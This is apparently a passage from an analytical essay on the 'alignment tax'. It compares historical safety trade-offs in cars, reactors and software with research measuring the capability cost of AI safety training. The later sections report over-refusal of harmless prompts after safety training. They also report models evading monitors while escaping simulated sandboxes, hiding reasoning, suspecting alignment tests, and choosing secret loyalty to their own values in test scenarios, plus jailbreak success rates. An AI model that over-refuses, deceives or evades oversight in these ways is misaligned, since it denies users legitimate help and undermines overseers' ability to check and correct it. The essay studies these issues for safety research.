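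Some of this success had other causes. Honda's cars were small, which improved their mileage and helped them sell when fuel prices rose steeply after 1973. The basic idea of the engine was also fifty years old. Texaco, Ford and Curtiss-Wright had all developed experimental engines based on it, none of which had gone into production. A historian who looked only at Honda would therefore overestimate how often this kind of research succeeds.

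The American companies correctly predicted that they would miss the deadline, though they were wrong that nobody could meet the limits. The Act allowed the head of the EPA to suspend the limits for a year if car makers could not comply. Vinsel's *Establishing the State of the Art* describes how the agency assessed the available technology and held hearings between 1972 and 1975 to decide whether to grant suspensions. Five manufacturers applied, including General Motors, Ford and Chrysler, and in April 1973 the EPA gave them the extra year, with weaker interim limits (*Decision of the Administrator*, 1973). By 1977, the magazine *Resources* reported, Congress had to revise the law because the deadlines had been postponed and car makers still had not met the original standards.

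Most manufacturers eventually relied on the catalytic converter, a device in the exhaust pipe that turns pollutants into less harmful gases. Lead ruins a converter, so from 1974 the EPA required unleaded petrol for cars that had one, as *Policy Evolution Under the Clean Air Act* notes. Refineries and petrol stations had to supply this fuel, so part of the cost fell outside the car industry. Honda's CVCC engine had met the 1975 limits very well, but Honda gave it up in the 1980s, when stricter limits favoured converters combined with electronic fuel injection.

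The roles in this case are also the reverse of those in the dispute about AI. The pessimists were the established specialists, who had factories full of equipment for making the old kind of engine. Honda had little to lose, and its managers thought the company needed a major innovation to survive against Toyota and Nissan.

### Moving along a frontier and moving the frontier

A trade-off frontier is the set of designs that can't be improved on one goal without getting worse on another. Suppose the best cars of one year can have 100 horsepower and travel 30 miles on a gallon, or have 150 horsepower and travel 24. Moving along the frontier from the first car to the second gives up 6 miles per gallon for the extra power. Ten years later, research has moved the frontier, so the best cars can have 100 horsepower and travel 36 miles, or 150 horsepower and travel 30. A company that used to sell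 the 100-horsepower car and now sells the 150-horsepower one is still giving up 6 miles per gallon, because it could have sold a car that travels 36. The loss is easy to miss because the mileage of the company's car is still 30.

Knittel (2011), in *Automobiles on Steroids*, separated these two effects for cars sold in the United States. He estimated how weight, horsepower and torque (turning force) traded off against fuel economy, and how this tradeoff shifted over the years. He estimated that fuel economy could have risen by nearly 60% from 1980 to 2006 if cars had kept their 1980 weight and power, though the exact figure is uncertain and his 2009 draft gave nearly 50%. Manufacturers instead used much of the progress to make cars heavier and more powerful.

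A gain of 60% over 26 years is about 1.8% a year. Suppose that a safety feature lowers fuel economy by 10% throughout this period. A car with the feature would still improve on the 1980 model by 44%. Buyers might conclude that the feature had not reduced fuel economy, because the new car would be both safer and more economical than the old one. But a rival without the feature would have 11% better mileage in 2006, just as in 1980. Likewise, the alignment tax may not be zero even if an AI model is both safer and more capable than last year's. To find out, someone has to compare the model with the best unsafe model that developers could build in the same year.

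Knittel's results also suggest that the difficulty of meeting a requirement depends heavily on how strict it is. He found that, with ordinary technical progress, manufacturers could meet the fuel economy standards adopted in 2007 by doing little more than stopping the growth in weight and power. To meet the stricter standards that the Obama administration had announced, they would also have to move along the frontier by making cars noticeably smaller or less powerful.

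Not all companies are on the frontier. In an earlier version of the paper, Knittel ranked Honda as the most fuel-efficient maker of passenger cars for a given weight and power, and found that American manufacturers had slipped relative to others over the years. A manufacturer that lags behind Honda may be able to meet a new requirement by catching up, while Honda would have to give something up or invent something.

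### Fewer faults in factories

Wickham Skinner, a professor at Harvard Business School, argued in 1969 that a factory can't be the best at everything and has to choose among goals such as low cost, quality and flexibility. Others later replied that good factories build these strengths on top of one another, usually starting with quality.

Improving quality can pay for itself up to a point, as an invented example shows. A factory makes 1,000 pumps, of which 80 are faulty and cost $50 each to repair, or $4,000 in all. The managers spend $1,500 on better training and more frequent checks, which reduces the number of faulty pumps to 20. Repairs now cost $1,000, so the factory saves $1,500 overall. Removing the last 20 faults would save at most another $1,000, so it would lower total costs only if it cost less than that.

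Researchers disagree widely about whether real factories face such trade-offs, so Rosenzweig and Easton (2010) pooled their findings in a meta-analysis, *Tradeoffs in Manufacturing*. Even when pooled, comparisons between factories can hide trade-offs within each one. A well-run factory may beat a badly run one on both cost and quality but still have to give up some of one to improve the other, just as a rich family may have both a bigger house and a better car than a poor one but still has to choose which to spend more on.

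The result can also depend on which factories researchers compare. Plants that use different production processes, such as a small-batch workshop and an assembly line, show a strong trade-off between low cost and customization. Among plants that use the same process, the trade-off can change or even disappear. Similarly, someone who compares two AI systems built in the same way might find that safety barely reduces competitiveness, and miss a large reduction caused by the choice of how to build them.

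### Why reactors became more expensive

Nuclear power plants in the United States became more expensive as more were built. In *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction*, Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020) examined 107 American plants and found that costs more than doubled each time the total capacity built doubled. Engineers had expected costs to fall with practice, and published forecasts assume a reduction of 1% to 10% per doubling. At the observed rate, three doublings made a plant about ten times as expensive, whereas a 6% reduction each time would have made it 17% cheaper.

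Eash-Gates and colleagues also looked separately at the four standard designs that the industry had built in large numbers, because averages over different designs could have hidden some that got cheaper. All four became more expensive as more plants were built, and in three of them the first plant was the cheapest.

Many people blame safety rules, and the timing partly supports this. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island plant, workers installed much less steel and concrete per hour. Regulators demanded more documentation and stationed inspectors at building sites. Between 1976 and 1987, 72% of the rise in costs came from indirect costs such as engineering services, supervision and temporary buildings, rather than from materials, equipment and labour for the plant itself. According to a government database from 1988, the increase came from a rapid succession of new rules, repeated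 design changes to satisfy them, rework and low morale.

But much of the waste had little to do with safety. According to interviews from the period, workers were unproductive for 75% of their scheduled hours. They waited for tools and materials, got in one another's way in crowded areas and lost time when crews' schedules clashed. Other researchers blame larger and more complicated reactors, a lack of standardization and an industry divided among too many owners. Costs also rose less in some other countries. They stayed about level in Japan between 1980 and 2011, and in France they fell when the same firm built several plants of the same model.

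Eash-Gates and colleagues tried to measure how much safety added to the cost of one part of a nuclear plant, the containment building, a steel and concrete shell that keeps radioactive material inside during an accident. The building's cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and they attribute roughly 30% of the increase to inspectors and other safety staff interrupting the work. The full effect of safety was probably larger, because the 30% leaves out a design change made partly for safety. The newer design cools the reactor by natural air flow, so it depends less on operators in an emergency, but it needs a steel shell five times as thick. The extra thickness was the largest single reason for the increase after 1987, but Eash-Gates and colleagues count it as research and development because the new design had several purposes. The building's direct cost was only 3–4% of the cost of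 a plant, so the same shares may not apply to the rest.

The American experience suggests that a safety requirement costs more when it comes after construction has begun. An engineer can change the thickness of a wall on a drawing in an afternoon, but if the rule changes after the concrete has set, a crew has to break up the wall and rebuild it while other crews wait. Builders also had few chances to learn from their mistakes, because each plant took years to finish and every site was different.

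People still predicted lower costs. The two reactors added to the Vogtle plant in Georgia used a modern design with prefabricated parts. By 2020 their estimated cost had risen from $14 billion to $25 billion, and it rose further before the second reactor began commercial operation in 2024. Crews at Vogtle and another recent site installed concrete eight to thirteen times more slowly than the industry's guidelines assume.

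### A safer programming language

Most operating system code that needs direct control of the machine is written in C and C++. These languages are fast, but they let a program read or write memory it shouldn't touch, and attackers can use such mistakes to take control. Programmers have known this since at least 1988, when a worm spread across the early internet partly by writing past the end of a block of memory.

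For decades the remedies slowed programs down or took a lot of work. Companies added checks that operated while programs ran, isolated programs from one another and fixed faults as people found them. Languages such as Java prevent most of these mistakes, but they need a helper program that clears unused memory while the software runs, which makes them unsuitable for some work. The language Rust, whose first stable version appeared in 2015, avoids most of this extra work at run time. Its compiler, the program that translates source code into machine instructions, checks how a program uses memory before anyone runs it and rejects unsafe code.

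Google began using Rust in Android, its operating system for phones, to improve security. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that the new code also needed less work. Changes written in Rust went through about 20% fewer revisions than C++ changes of similar size and spent about 25% less time in review. Engineers withdrew medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ ones. The number of memory flaws found in Android each year fell from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024 (The Hacker News, 2025).

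Vander Stoep estimates that Rust code has 0.2 memory flaws per million lines, while Android's C and C++ code has had about 1,000. The Rust figure comes from one flaw in about five million lines, and Google caught that flaw before release. Even allowing for luck, the true rate is unlikely to exceed about 1.1 per million lines, so chance alone can't explain the gap. A more serious problem with the comparison is that people have had much longer to find flaws in the older code.

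The productivity figures need more caution because they come from Google, and nobody assigned tasks to the two languages at random. If teams used Rust mainly for new components and C++ for changes to complicated old ones, Rust would look better than it is. Vander Stoep did compare changes of similar size by overlapping groups of engineers, which removes some of the possible bias. The figures also leave out the cost of training programmers and preparing Android for a second language. The advantage in review time grew a lot between 2023 and 2024, and he suspects this was because the team had become more experienced with Rust. A company that had tested Rust for only a year might therefore have found a much smaller benefit.

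Two things seem to have made safety compatible with competitiveness here. Research on programming languages made it possible for programmers to have both direct control of memory and protection against most memory mistakes. Security also improved productivity, because code checked by the compiler has fewer errors for people to find and fix later. No law made Google switch, and a competitor that wants to save work has good reason to switch too.

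### Speed that processors had borrowed from security

In January 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, two families of flaws that together affected nearly all modern computers. A processor often has to wait for data before it can determine which instruction comes next. To save time, it predicts the next instructions and starts running them, then discards the results if the prediction was wrong. But the discarded work leaves traces in the processor's cache, a small, fast memory. An attacker can cause a wrong prediction that makes the processor read secret data, then work out the secret by measuring which data the processor fetches quickly.

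Processors had given buyers extra speed by guessing in this way for more than twenty years, and hardly anyone had seen it as a trade-off with security. When software companies released protections, Microsoft reported slowdowns of less than 10% on recent computers and larger ones on older machines. Researchers kept finding related flaws, and Intel warned that the fix for one made public in 2023 could slow some kinds of work by up to 50%.

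In this case, it was the unsafe design that seemed to offer speed with no drawback. The speed helped processor makers sell their chips, and customers later had to deal with slower computers and emergency updates. Newer chips include some protection in the hardware, which reduces the slowdown, but designers can't stop processors from guessing without making them far slower. Competition had made that speed the standard every later design had to match before anybody knew the drawbacks.

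### The falling price of proof

Testing a program can show that it works on the inputs someone tried, while formal verification proves that it has some property for every possible input. A person or a computer writes the proof in a precise language, and a small, trusted program called a proof checker confirms each step. The proof takes work to write, but it doesn't slow the software down because it doesn't run along with it.

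The best-known early success was seL4, the core of an operating system. In 2009 its developers, the Trustworthy Systems group, finished a proof that its roughly 10,000 lines of code always do what its specification requires. The proof ran to 200,000 lines, and the group says the whole project took about 25 person-years. It estimated that it could do the same again in less than 10, because much of the time had gone into new research and tools. Even so, few companies could afford that much work for ordinary software.

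AI has made such proofs much easier to produce. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) that its model Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs use. Anthropic carried out the project in a few weeks with a company called Theorem. Claude wrote about 180 million lines of proof, 900 times as many as seL4 needed, and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs, according to the Russian news site OpenNET (2026).

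The properties were much weaker than those in the seL4 proof, so comparing only the time would be misleading. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that Claude proved that certain test programs built from the libraries end normally, without a crash or memory error, on any input smaller than 64 megabytes. The proofs assume a simplified model of the computer and don't rule out other bugs, such as a library giving the wrong answer.

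Other projects suggest that the improvement extends beyond one company and one kind of chip. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof that covers the whole execution of a program on x86, a widely used type of processor that is harder to model than the one in Anthropic's project. In *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (Shlyakhtun, Gryzlov and colleagues, 2026), AI agents wrote proofs about part of a program that unpacks compressed files. The agents worked on one component for 1,595 sessions, while people kept control of the specifications, which state exactly what the agents had to prove.

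Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that writing these specifications is now the harder part. They work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in saying that customers still need experts, but their argument is sound. A proof checker can confirm that a program meets its specification, but not that the specification covers everything the program's users care about. "Never read outside this block of memory" is easy to write precisely, but nobody knows how to do the same for "do what people want." As proofs become easier, they can therefore help secure the software around an AI, such as the barrier that keeps it off the internet, long before they can show that the AI itself is safe.

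### The cases side by side

| Case | Second goal | What people expected | Cost at first | Cost later | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car exhaust | 90% less pollution | Car makers called it impossible | Delays for most makers, but better mileage for Honda | Converters and unleaded petrol | Research moved the frontier, and fuel suppliers paid part of the cost |
| Car fuel economy | More miles per gallon | Meeting the 2007 standards would need little sacrifice | Slower growth in power and weight | Smaller cars under stricter standards | Research moved the frontier, but the trade-off remained |
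| Factory quality | Fewer faults | Skinner expected a trade-off with cost | Training and checks | Fewer repairs, up to a point | Quality served cost, and some factories had slack |
| Nuclear power | Fewer and smaller accidents | Each doubling of capacity would lower costs by 1–10% | The first plants were usually the cheapest | Costs more than doubled with each doubling | Rules changed during construction, and sites were badly run |
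| Rust in Android | Fewer memory flaws | Security usually meant slower software or slower work | Training and new tools | About 25% less review time | Research moved the frontier, and security served productivity |
| Spectre | Secrets that other programs can't read | Hardly anyone expected a cost | None until 2018 | Slowdowns from a few percent to 50% on some work | Makers had shifted the cost to later users |
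| Formal verification | Proof that software has no errors of a certain kind | Years of expert work | 25 person-years for seL4 | A few weeks for weaker proofs about 123 libraries | Research and AI moved the frontier |

### What the cheap cases have in common

Safety came cheaply where people could measure failure and try again quickly. A laboratory can test a car's exhaust in a day, so the EPA could check both Honda's claims and Detroit's objections. Rust's compiler rejects a memory mistake within seconds or minutes, and a proof checker accepts or rejects a proof regardless of who wrote it. Reactor builders had no such test, because serious accidents were too rare to show whether one plant was safer than another. Regulators instead had to examine how each company designed and built its plants, which produced paperwork that better engineering ideas did not make cheaper.

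AI developers have some of these advantages. They can run a model through thousands of tests in a day and retrain it within weeks. Many failures are easy to count, such as an agent deleting its user's files. For these failures, AI safety is closer to Rust than to nuclear power, and developers seem likely to find solutions that keep their models competitive.

The failure that worries pessimists most is harder to measure, because an AI that behaves well only while it is too weak to do otherwise can pass the same tests as a safe one. Researchers can't learn by trial and error from a system that has taken control, and they could learn little from a long run without a disaster, just as reactor regulators did. Safety requirements are also likely to keep changing, because new abilities bring new dangers. Changing requirements did much to raise the cost of American reactors, although developers can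 change software more easily than builders can change a reactor.

Time may be the scarcest resource. Honda needed only four years, but it started from a fifty-year-old idea. Android's gains from Rust came 37 years after the 1988 worm. Meanwhile, companies kept selling unsafe software because each flaw did limited harm and they could usually fix it afterwards. AI could shorten the research, as it has with formal proofs, but only where people can specify what they want and check the result.

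The Spectre vulnerability suggests that any measurement of the alignment tax could be too low. In 2017, a buyer comparing processors would have found that protecting one program's secrets from another did not reduce performance, because hardly anyone knew that the protection was missing. A comparison between safe and unsafe AI can likewise include only the dangers that researchers have already discovered.

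## What does safety cost in present AI systems?

Researchers usually measure the alignment tax as a model's test score before safety training minus its score afterwards. Anyone with an open model and a few chips can do this, and many people now have.

The result leaves out most of what a company would count as the cost of safety, such as a two-month delay, the salaries of safety staff, and the computing power that safeguards use while the model is running. A model can refuse half of the harmless requests it receives and still be as good at maths as before. The measured tax may also be zero for a model that a company decides is too dangerous to release, even though the company earns nothing from it.

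### Early losses and repairs

*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) credits Amanda Askell and colleagues at Anthropic with the first study of the alignment tax, in 2021. They gave language models a long prompt showing a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, which made small models worse at some other tasks but not large ones. In 2022 Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI found clearer losses in InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. InstructGPT became worse at translating French and at some reading tests, but mixing text from the original training into RLHF greatly reduced these losses. Other researchers later averaged a model's parameters from before and after RLHF. According to *A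 Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, this worked better than the alternatives in one comparison, but a slight loss remained.

### Larger losses in reasoning models

Reasoning models write out a long chain of steps before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained one, s1.1-32B, on 1,000 harmful questions paired with safe responses. In one version of the training data, the reasoning before each refusal was the same sentence, saying that the model should not answer. In the other, the reasoning discussed the question at length.

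The one-sentence reasoning cut the share of harmful answers from 60.4% to 0.8%, but the model's average score on three maths and science tests fell from 63.4 to 32.5. The longer reasoning cut that share only to 30.8%, but the average score fell less, to 56.3.

A score of 32.5 is lower than the 40.8 that the underlying model scored before it was trained to reason. Training on 1,000 examples of one-sentence thinking probably taught the model to think less, which would harm its maths whatever the sentence was about. The smaller loss is also less certain than it looks, because one of the three tests, a mathematics competition, has only 30 questions, and three more wrong answers there account for almost half of the fall in the average.

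The results also varied between models. The longer reasoning lowered a DeepSeek model's score on a science test by only 1 point, perhaps because a related DeepSeek model had written that reasoning. The same data lowered the score of a model called LIMO by 8 points, and its harmful answers became slightly more common.

Huang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off seems unavoidable when developers train a model first to reason and then to be safe. But they tested only training by imitation, and they acknowledge that reinforcement learning might give different results. Their safety training also took only about 10 to 15 minutes on eight chips, so the study doesn't show what a careful developer could achieve.

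Training the model to reason had also damaged its safety, raising its share of harmful answers from 16.7% to 60.4%. But reasoning doesn't have to make models dangerous. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) tested 32 models, and the three safest were all reasoning models.

### When safety and skill share a direction

A language model's behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training changes them in small steps, each in the direction that improves some score fastest. Safety training damages a skill when a step that makes the model safer also makes it worse at that skill.

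Suppose a model has only two parameters. Raising the first by 0.01 raises its reasoning score by 0.01 but lowers its safety score by 0.03. Raising the second by 0.01 raises its safety score by 0.04 and doesn't affect reasoning. The quickest way to improve safety is to lower the first parameter by 0.03 for every 0.04 that the second rises. A step of that size raises the safety score by 0.25 and lowers the reasoning score by 0.03.

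A method called gradient projection removes the part of the training step that affects reasoning. The first parameter stays the same and the second still rises by 0.04, so safety improves by 0.16 and reasoning doesn't change. If training then lengthens the step to its original size, the second parameter rises by 0.05 and safety improves by 0.20, which is 80% of the original gain, still without affecting reasoning.

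If the first parameter had no effect on safety, the two directions would be at right angles, and safety training in small steps would not affect the model's reasoning. If raising that parameter improved both scores, safety training would improve the model's reasoning.

Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, builds a theory on this geometry, using directions in a model's internal signals instead of its parameters. For a single skill, the tax rate is

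$$\tau = \cos^2\alpha,$$

where α is the angle between the direction of safety and the direction of the skill. The share of the possible safety gain that leaves the skill unchanged is √(1 − τ). In the example, τ is 0.36 and the share is 0.8. But squaring removes the sign, so τ would also be 0.36 if the shared direction helped both safety and reasoning. A high rate therefore shows that safety and the skill are connected, not that one harms the other.

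In a space with thousands of dimensions, two unrelated directions are almost always nearly perpendicular. In Young's model, 40 skills that have nothing to do with safety produce a tax rate of about 10% in a system with 400 dimensions, but only 1% in one with 4,000. This accidental part of the tax shrinks as models grow, unless the number of skills grows just as fast.

The rest of the tax doesn't shrink as models grow, because it comes from useful skills that overlap with harmful ones. For example, persuasive writing and manipulation both require a good idea of what the reader believes and which appeals will work. If they are largely the same skill, a larger model can't separate them.

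If this theory is right, optimists and pessimists could each be right about different skills. Young proposes measuring the tax on each skill in models of increasing size to see whether it keeps falling or levels off. No experiments have tested the theory yet, and it describes only small changes to a model.

### Methods that reduce the loss

Several groups have tried projection on real models. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* uses a few hundred examples of general tasks to estimate which directions to protect. On Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary safety training lowered the average score on six general tests from 56.9 to 51.8, while training with projection lowered it only to 55.0. With projection, the model's score for following instructions almost fully recovered, but its score on exam questions was slightly lower than with ordinary safety training. In a simpler version of the experiment, training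 took about 60% longer with projection.

Projection protects only the skills that researchers think to include. When they used only examples of helpful answers, the model still lost much of its factual accuracy. This version of projection also removes any overlap that would have helped both goals.

In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) correct a safety step only when it conflicts with reasoning. They prove an upper limit on the total loss that depends on the squares of the step sizes, so taking twice as many steps of half the size halves the limit. They also train on maths and coding problems alongside safety.

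The average of five ability tests fell only from 65.5 to 64.8 on a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters. On DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, a score for safe reasoning rose from 38 to 73, while the score on exam questions fell by 1.3 points. Sun and colleagues describe these results as effectively eliminating the safety tax. That is too generous, because the smaller model's score on one coding test fell from 39.8 to 33.7, and small gains on three other tests offset less than half of that drop.

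The smaller model's refusal rate on harmless questions that sound dangerous also rose, from 4.7% to 47.7%. Extra training on such questions reduced the rate to 22.3%, but the ability results appear to come from the version without this training, judging by the matching safety scores. Ordinary customers would see a lower refusal rate than in these tests, because few of their questions sound dangerous.

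In *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) let the model write its own answers during training. They give a frozen copy of the model each answer, along with an extra instruction to be safe. Training then moves the model's probabilities for each word towards the copy's. The two sets of probabilities differ most in the first ten or so words, where the model starts to comply or refuse, so most of the training affects that decision and leaves the rest of the model's behaviour alone.

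After Fu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, its harmful answers fell from 27.3% to 1.9%, and its average score for reasoning and coding rose from 84.0 to 86.6. But three of the five models they trained lost some ability, by 0.3, 1.2 and 3.7 points. Qwen3-8B also became more cautious, refusing 11.3% of one set of harmless prompts, up from 0.5%.

### Teaching safety from the start

All these methods repair a model that has already learned most of what it knows. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, instead put safety lessons into the text from which a model first learns language. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some of them on text that included about 1% artificial documents in which AIs face tempting choices and behave well.

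The test had 4,174 scenarios, each with a good and a bad option. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' specification or secretly loyal to the AI's own values. The ordinary model chose the bad option 45% of the time, and the model trained on the extra documents chose it 9% of the time. On scenarios without matching documents, the rate fell from 40% to 6%, so the model had learned more than a list of answers. Removing most text about AI from the training data helped less, reducing the 45% rate to 31%.

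The benefit remained after the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the ordinary model chose badly 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained with the extra documents. That model averaged 45% on seven ability tests, while the ordinary model averaged 49%. The average was 47% when the extra documents came only near the end of pretraining. Tice and colleagues couldn't afford to train each model several times, so part of this loss may be chance.

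These scenarios are much more relevant to the dispute about safe AI than refusals of rude or dangerous questions are. But picking the better of two written options is easy, and models this small can't carry out a long deception even if they choose it.

The table compares the main results, but only roughly, because the tests differ. The figures for Tice and colleagues compare two separate models, and in their row the first column counts bad choices instead of harmful answers.

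| Experiment | Model | Harmful answers | Average ability score | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, one-sentence reasoning | s1.1-32B | 60.4% → 0.8% | 63.4 → 32.5 | Not reported |
| Huang and colleagues, longer reasoning | s1.1-32B | 60.4% → 30.8% | 63.4 → 56.3 | Not reported |
| Sun and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 48.3% → 1.0% | 65.5 → 64.8 | 4.7% → 47.7% |
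| Fu and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 27.3% → 1.9% | 84.0 → 86.6 | 0.8% → 6.2% |
| Tice and colleagues | Their own, 6.9 billion parameters | 34% → 9% | 49 → 45 | Not reported |

With careful methods, models usually lose a few points or less on these tests of ability. Studies that also counted refusals of harmless prompts found that they increased. A company that looked only at ability scores would miss these refusals, which are the side effect its customers are most likely to notice.

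### Who pays, and for how long

The safety cost can also depend on the user's language. In *Who Pays More for Safety?*, Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) took four open models and made a second version of each by removing the internal direction that produces refusals. Both versions answered harmless prompts that sound dangerous, and another AI judged which answer was more helpful. The study measured the safety cost as how often the judge preferred the modified version's answer.

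This cost was on average 19.3 points higher in five other languages than in English for Gemma-3, and 10.9 points higher for Qwen2.5. The difference was only 0.6 points for Llama-3.3, and for Qwen3 the cost was 10.3 points lower outside English. Yoon and colleagues say the cost is consistently higher for non-English users, but this clearly holds for only two of the four models. Answer length explains part of the gaps for Gemma-3 and Qwen2.5, which fell to 13.3 and 8.0 points when Yoon and colleagues compared only answers of similar length.

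Refusals explained only part of the helpfulness lost to safety training. Even when both versions answered, the judge often preferred the one without safety training because it gave more practical detail. A developer who counts refusals in English could therefore considerably underestimate the loss.

Some safeguards leave the model unchanged but use computing power every time someone asks a question. Anthropic runs classifiers, separate programs that check conversations for attempts to get help with things like biological weapons. In early 2025 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues reported in *Constitutional Classifiers* that their system cut the success rate of such attempts from 86% to 4.4% in automated tests. It increased the computing power needed to run the model by 23.7% and the share of refused requests by 0.38 percentage points.

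A year later, Anthropic described a design that needs less computation. A simple check of the model's internal signals screens every conversation and passes only the suspicious ones to a more compute-intensive classifier. This reduced the extra computation to about 1% and refusals to about 0.05% of requests. For a company that spends $1 billion a year running its models, the classifiers would cost about $10 million instead of $237 million.

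This is good evidence for the specialists' case, because the overhead of one real safeguard fell by more than 90% in a year while the protection remained strong. But it covers only a narrow kind of safety. The classifiers stop people from misusing a model, but they aren't designed to make the model itself trustworthy.

### Can the tax be negative?

Some researchers argue that making a model safer can also make it more capable, so that the safety tax is negative. Developers adopted RLHF largely because customers preferred models trained this way to raw ones, and it also made the models less likely to produce dangerous or abusive text. If more techniques improve both safety and usefulness, companies will adopt them without a law or agreement requiring it.

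Several measurements suggest that safety training need not make a model perform worse. After Fu and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B safety training, it scored 2.5 points higher. In an experiment by Yoon and colleagues, a judge rating only helpfulness preferred the safety-trained version of Gemma-3 more than 80% of the time in English.

But in each case something other than safety may explain the gain. Qwen3-8B improved only on the two coding tests and did slightly worse on maths and science. An older safety method raised its score on one of the coding tests almost as much, so the gain may come from extra practice at writing answers in a certain format. Removing refusals from Gemma-3 also lowered its scores on ordinary tasks, which may partly explain why the safety-trained version did better.

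Comparing scores before and after training can also be misleading when the training covers more than safety. Suppose a model scores 70, then 72 after training on safety and maths together, so the measured tax is −2. If the same model scores 74 after training on maths alone, the safe model is still 2 points behind. Sun and colleagues trained on maths and coding as well as safety, so their small losses might look larger next to a model trained only on maths and coding.

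The same objection applies to RLHF. Human raters reward both helpfulness and harmlessness, but a competitor could ask them to reward only helpfulness. Most customers would still prefer the resulting model to a raw language model, and some would prefer it to the safe version because it would refuse fewer requests.

A technique that makes a model more useful may not make it safe. RLHF rewards behaviour that people recognize as good. A model can earn that reward by avoiding harm, or by avoiding only the harm that people would notice. As long as people can check the model's work, the difference may hardly matter, and the model will be pleasant to use and fairly safe. But if they can't check it, the same training could hide a problem instead of removing it.

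A convincing negative tax would need a technique whose safety a rival couldn't remove without also losing performance. An agent that predicts how its actions affect other people might be both more considerate and a better colleague, but a ruthless agent could use the same predictions to manipulate people. None of the experiments here demonstrates a technique that meets this requirement.

### Is this the safety that people disagree about?

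The pessimists mainly worry about whether an AI more capable than its overseers will behave well when they can't check what it does. Most of the tests above instead measure whether a model refuses requests that people consider harmful. Huang and colleagues, for example, treat a request for the Spanish equivalent of an English swear word as harmful. A model can become much better at refusing such requests without becoming any more trustworthy with a company's bank account.

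Safety training has not yet made even refusal reliable. After the training by Fu and colleagues, Qwen3-8B almost never gave harmful answers to direct requests. But when they tried a large collection of human-written tricks, at least one worked for 61.6% of 159 harmful requests. The measured safety tax is therefore for partial safety, and the tax for full safety could be much larger. Young similarly notes that his theory takes the direction of safety as given, so it can't show whether researchers have chosen the right one.

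Whether good behaviour carries over to new situations matters more for the dispute than a few points on a maths test. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic reported that training older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced the models' own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Training on documents explaining how Anthropic wants Claude to behave, and why, also helped, as did stories about AIs that behave well. Training models directly on cases like those in the test improved their results on the test but not on separate audits.

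This result is a reason for caution about the other measurements in this section, because a method can produce an excellent safety score by training a model specifically for the test. The training that carried over beyond the test taught reasons and advice instead of the tested behaviour, which suggests a better approach. But people could still judge the answers of the models in these experiments.

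Jack Lindsey, of Anthropic's interpretability team (which studies what happens inside models), was less hopeful in his December 2026 *Interpretability team priorities update*. He wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. As with Hubinger's warning, his employer would benefit from the opposite conclusion.

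The better training generalizes, the less often developers have to teach good behaviour again, so generalization also affects whether safety becomes a smaller share of the cost of larger projects. Kutasov and colleagues give some reason to hope that the share will shrink, but Lindsey's assessment suggests that developers can't yet count on it.

People can partly make up for unreliable training by watching what a model does. This is easier with reasoning models, because they write down many of their steps, which another AI can read. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that the leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. It also found that they can better control what their reasoning shows when asked to. When the institute told models to escape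 from weak simulated sandboxes (closed testing environments), recent models more often than earlier ones got past a monitor that could see only their actions. The institute concluded that other methods can't yet fully replace visible reasoning.

The same report casts doubt on safety scores in general. In 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, one of Anthropic's most capable models, considered that it might be in an alignment test. A model might behave well because it suspects a test, so its score may be weak evidence of how it would behave when it believed the situation was real.

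In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026), Wang and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the causes of the change. They found that a model's ability to reason without writing anything down closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Pretraining is also one of the main sources of a model's general ability. If better pretraining causes hidden reasoning, developers may eventually have to choose between a more capable model and one whose reasoning people can follow. Comparing a model's scores before and after safety training would not reveal any capability given up for readable reasoning, because the developer would have made that choice before safety training began.

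## How should the two kinds of evidence be combined?

Suppose a specialist gives some method a 90% chance of making advanced AI both safe and competitive, but only 20% of comparable research projects have reached their goal. Both figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured either. An outsider could start from the 20% and adjust it, which gives 41% in the calculations below. They could also average the two figures (55%), use the 90% and ignore the 20%, or discount the 90% for the chance that the specialist's reasoning is wrong (69%).

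### Start from a base rate and adjust it

This rule makes forecasters look at the record first and still leaves room for whatever is special about the new case. The difficulty is deciding how far to adjust. One answer is to move from the base rate b towards the specialist's estimate s by a fraction r:

$$b + r(s-b).$$

Here r reflects how closely such estimates have matched results in the past. If they have been worthless, r is 0 and the forecast stays at 20%. If r is 0.3, the forecast is 41%. AI safety specialists don't have a long enough record to calculate r, so an outsider has to guess it.

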